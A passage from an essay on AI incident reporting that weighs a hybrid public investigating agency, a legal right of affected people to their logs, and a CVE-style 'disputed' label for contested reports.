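The strongest alternative to a volunteer panel is a public agency that investigates incidents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises its proposal for one in its *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”*. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could choose to report others, and members of the public could also submit reports. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents and recommend safety measures.

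CSET has good reasons for combining the three kinds of reporting. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. Mandatory reporting has gaps too. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it far from clear whether even the Hugging Face break-in triggered existing state laws. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal reporting hub that would keep reports confidential and let only government agencies see sensitive details of AI systems.

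An agency with investigators could establish facts that a panel working only from documents cannot. It would also be slow and selective. The Texas crash investigation took almost 22 months, and few agencies would put that much effort into a dispute over an accountant's invoices. A panel could take the smaller disputes and refer the serious ones to the agency. *Beyond Training* adds that the investigator should be separate from both the companies and the regulator, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

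The United States may not have such an agency for some time. McGregor expects a hard political fight over any public collection of data that increases powerful companies' liability, and advises governments to start with security incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define the main terms and set out a path to federal reporting.

### A legal right to the data

Perez cites a 2026 recommendation by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, to address the cause of the problem through statutory access to incident data. The nonprofit's related report, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), draws on a meeting of 36 experts, who noted that investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved or how someone had modified it. The report recommends registering AI systems in high-stakes uses, with rules on how long to keep information and when regulators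 or affected people may see it.

If affected people had a right to their own logs, the patient in the second invented report could have obtained the March conversation before the vendor deleted it, and nine experts wouldn't have had to argue about a screenshot. In disputes like this, that right would probably do more good than any refinement of the voting rules.

Someone with expertise still has to interpret the data. The Future Society points out that regulators often lack that expertise, and that the AI safety institutes that have it can't enforce anything. A panel could supply some of the expertise and ask a regulator to use its powers to demand the logs. Perez notes that the EU's own scientific panel on AI can't compel access itself, so it would have to work in much the same way. Cross-border cases would be harder, since a regulator in the patient's country may have little power over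 a vendor in another. Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) describes another Future Society report on this problem, which judges existing arrangements for sharing information inadequate.

### The "disputed" label

Software security has a method that takes much less work. The CVE programme gives publicly known software vulnerabilities standard identification numbers. If a vendor or someone else contests whether a flaw is really a vulnerability, the programme can tag the record "disputed". It then points readers to public references on the disagreement, without deciding who is right.

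An AI register could adopt this label immediately, without a panel or a new law. The patient's report could have carried it from the first day, with links to the screenshot and the vendor's denial, instead of waiting months for two rounds of votes. For readers who must decide now whether to trust a chatbot's medical advice, that is more useful than a careful verdict later.

The label works better for software than it would for AI, though, because anyone with the right version of a program can usually test a disputed flaw themselves. Nobody outside the vendor can test a withdrawn chatbot, so the patient's report could stay "disputed" indefinitely. A vendor could also contest every report about its products, and the label would soon mean only that the vendor had replied. The register could limit this by requiring a specific objection, such as "our logs contain no deletion command", and by sending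 the most serious disputes to the panel.
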